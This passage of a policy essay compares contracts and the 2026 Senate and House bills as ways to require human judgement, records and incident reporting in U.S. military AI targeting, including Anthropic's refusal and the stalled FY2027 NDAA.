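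The government could withdraw that tolerance through its contracts. The General Services Administration's draft clause for civilian agencies would forbid AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". If the Pentagon adopted similar wording, OpenAI might have to justify each refusal by citing a law.

Tillipman's objection applies to all these positions. A deal between the government and one company involves no public debate, binds only those who sign it and can change within days. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, announced new surveillance terms on X after a public backlash. The backlash may have improved the wording, but the public cannot object to terms it never sees. The administration is cutting back the standard purchasing rules, so more depends on what each company negotiates. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these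 questions.

She makes a convincing case that contracts are not enough, but that does not mean a company should drop its limits while it waits for Congress. Anthropic's refusal may even have helped start the legislative effort, since the Arms Control Association attributes the recent Senate bills to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy.

### Does speed rule out human approval?

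Human approval makes a defence less effective when attacks arrive faster than people can approve the responses. Suppose twenty missiles will all hit a base in 90 seconds, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception. The officer can approve only nine in that time, so the other eleven missiles will get through.

Even legislators who want tighter limits accept this. In June 2026, three Democratic senators introduced bills on military AI, and each left room for automatic defence:

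- Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban autonomous weapons, but not supervised systems that defend bases and crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The defence must have a defined area and period.
- Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would exempt similar systems from senior review, unless they would fire in densely populated areas or near essential civilian infrastructure.
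- Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would allow systems "designed to intercept incoming threats" if human supervision remains part of the design.

A limited exception therefore answers most of the argument that defensive systems must act faster than a person can, but its scope matters. Gillibrand's exception for local defence covers only bases and platforms with people present, so an uncrewed ship under attack by a drone swarm would have to wait for an operator to select the drones as targets. Directive 3000.09 and Schiff's bill would both let the ship defend itself under human supervision.

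Speed is a weaker reason to skip human approval when the United States is attacking than when it is defending, because the attacker can usually choose when to strike. For most of the Iran campaign, a handful of reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each target. The hard cases are targets that will soon move or fire again, since an officer who can assess one missile launcher in three minutes cannot assess thirty in that time.

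An enemy that lets its weapons choose their own targets might gain an advantage in some cases. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries introduce, and that a new AI policy could be out of date in six months.

Under Gillibrand's bill, the defence secretary could ask Congress to allow a particular autonomous weapon, explaining why one with more human control would not do. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. A committee could hold the resolution for no more than 20 days, Senate debate would last at most ten hours, and the permission would expire after three years. This process is fast for Congress but would be slow in a war, whereas the parties to a contract could change an hourly limit in an afternoon.

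### Would a less strict supplier take the work?

Altman expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Events partly support the idea that a strict clause moves the work to other companies. OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and by May eight companies had agreements for classified networks. Refusing made sense if Anthropic wanted to keep its own model out of certain uses, but its refusal alone could do little to prevent those uses altogether.

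But changing suppliers takes time. The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran while the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk. Tillipman also describes how Anthropic's refusal put pressure on a competitor. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. One company's refusal can therefore improve another's contract, though in this case only the surveillance terms visibly changed.

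A supplier's bargaining power will shrink as the department gains access to more models. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's defence bill, includes sections on competition in AI procurement and on adding alternative models to the department's generative AI platform. More choice would address the Pentagon's legitimate concern about depending on one company, but it would also make a strict supplier easier to replace. Suppliers could try to agree on a common clause, but that might raise antitrust problems. A statute that applied whichever supplier the department chose would remove the advantage of offering looser limits.

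### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee voted 18–9 in June to advance the bill. The rules largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and include substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted them into the main text, so they have some support in both parties.

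The Arms Control Association describes the main requirements:

- **Human judgement:** the department must "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment".
- **Means of intervention:** operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it fails.
- **Records:** systems must keep the data and logic behind target selection.
- **Incident repository:** the department must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

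The text also forbids letting AI decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate text improves on Directive 3000.09's design rule because it would also govern what officers do. It covers systems "designed and employed" by the department and requires department personnel to exercise judgement. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. That could close the directive's gap on software that recommends targets.

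But "appropriate levels" remains undefined. None of the listed requirements determines how long a review must take or whether one approval may cover thirty vehicles. The text also refers to "ultimate human responsibility", which Kelly's bill defines as a person's ability to exercise "informed human agency", including the ability to understand the context and stop the weapon when appropriate. An officer who never opened an image might still have had that ability.

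Kelly's bill has other qualifications that a drafter should avoid. Its design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duty to include a way to stop the weapon applies "when appropriate given system design". The department could design a weapon without a way to stop it, then argue that the weapon's design made one inappropriate.

The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the same bill calls for AI agents "at scale and speed". If the department does so, officers will have more recommendations to review under a standard that does not specify what a review involves.

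### How the rival bills differ

| | Senate committee | Gillibrand | Schiff | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed after review | Banned, with listed exceptions; Congress may allow others | Allowed after senior review | Unsupervised ones need certification by the testing director |
| Who is responsible | Personnel, commanders and operators | An identified decision-maker or chain of them | The highest-ranking officer with command over the system | A commander or operator |
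| Records | Target selection data and logic | Logs good enough for an investigation | Selection data, logic and operators' actions | Selection data, logic and operators' actions |
| Main weakness | "Appropriate levels" has no definition | Many duties apply "as appropriate to the application" | One officer may answer for a whole "class of engagements" | Duties apply only as far as "practicable" |

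Gillibrand's bill is the strictest on weapons and the clearest on recommendation software. It would require a senior official to approve AI that supports lethal targeting before the military uses it in operations. It would also prohibit AI from selecting nuclear targets, a ban the committee left out.

Schiff's bill would do the most to stop the department from loosening its own rules. It would fix the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025 and write the directive's narrow definition of a target group into law. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications could not attack a target that no operator had selected. But the highest-ranking officer in charge of a system may be far removed from the person who approves a target.

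Kelly's repository would record cases in which a system selected the wrong target, even if nobody fired. Such near misses could reveal a faulty model before it killed anyone. The department would base the repository on aviation safety reporting, and operators could report problems without fear of reprisal.

None of these texts would clearly forbid the strike on the thirty vehicles. An officer with authority selected a particular group, an operator could stop the drones, and the department could have kept a record of both. The July House bill would do more in this case because it requires verifying targets without AI.

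### Where the defence bill stands

The House committee's version is less detailed than the Senate's. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the decisions to the department. The full House passed its defence bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

The Senate bill has stalled. On 14 July, a motion to begin considering it got a 50–46 majority, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion to take it up on 27 July. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to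 include strong AI rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. No later vote appears to be public.

If the bill advances, the two chambers will have to agree on one text. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, so some AI rules may survive. But negotiators could choose the House's approach, which would still leave the Pentagon to write most of the rules itself.

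### What each route can do

A statute could impose a duty on the department no matter which model it used. An integrator could not leave that duty out of its contract, and the duty would outlast a two-year agreement. Congress could also pay for more reviewers and give inspectors access to records that no supplier may see. Gillibrand's bill would normally require 15 days' notice to the armed services committees before the military first used a new category of high-risk AI.

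A contract can be more specific than a statute. It can make approvals lapse after an hour for one model and change the limit when the next version arrives. It can address a weakness that only the supplier knows about, and the supplier can build the rule into the software. It can also be stricter than anything a majority in Congress would support.

A contract gives the supplier a claim if the department breaks its promise, even if that claim is worth little. Neither Gillibrand's bill nor Kelly's gives a supplier or an injured civilian a right to sue. If the department ignored such a law, enforcement would depend largely on Congress. Congress apparently did not press Hegseth when he sent it six incomplete notices about Anthropic.

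Congress could combine the two routes by requiring the department to put a clause in every AI contract. Gillibrand's bill would do this for security incidents and dangerous model behaviour. The clause would go into new contracts from 30 days after the bill became law, and into existing ones within 90 days. Suppliers would have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours and most concerning behaviour within seven days.

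That clause places duties only on the supplier, but Congress could use the same method to make the department promise outside audits and individual approval of targets. The department could then no longer object that a company had imposed the limit, or avoid it by choosing another supplier.
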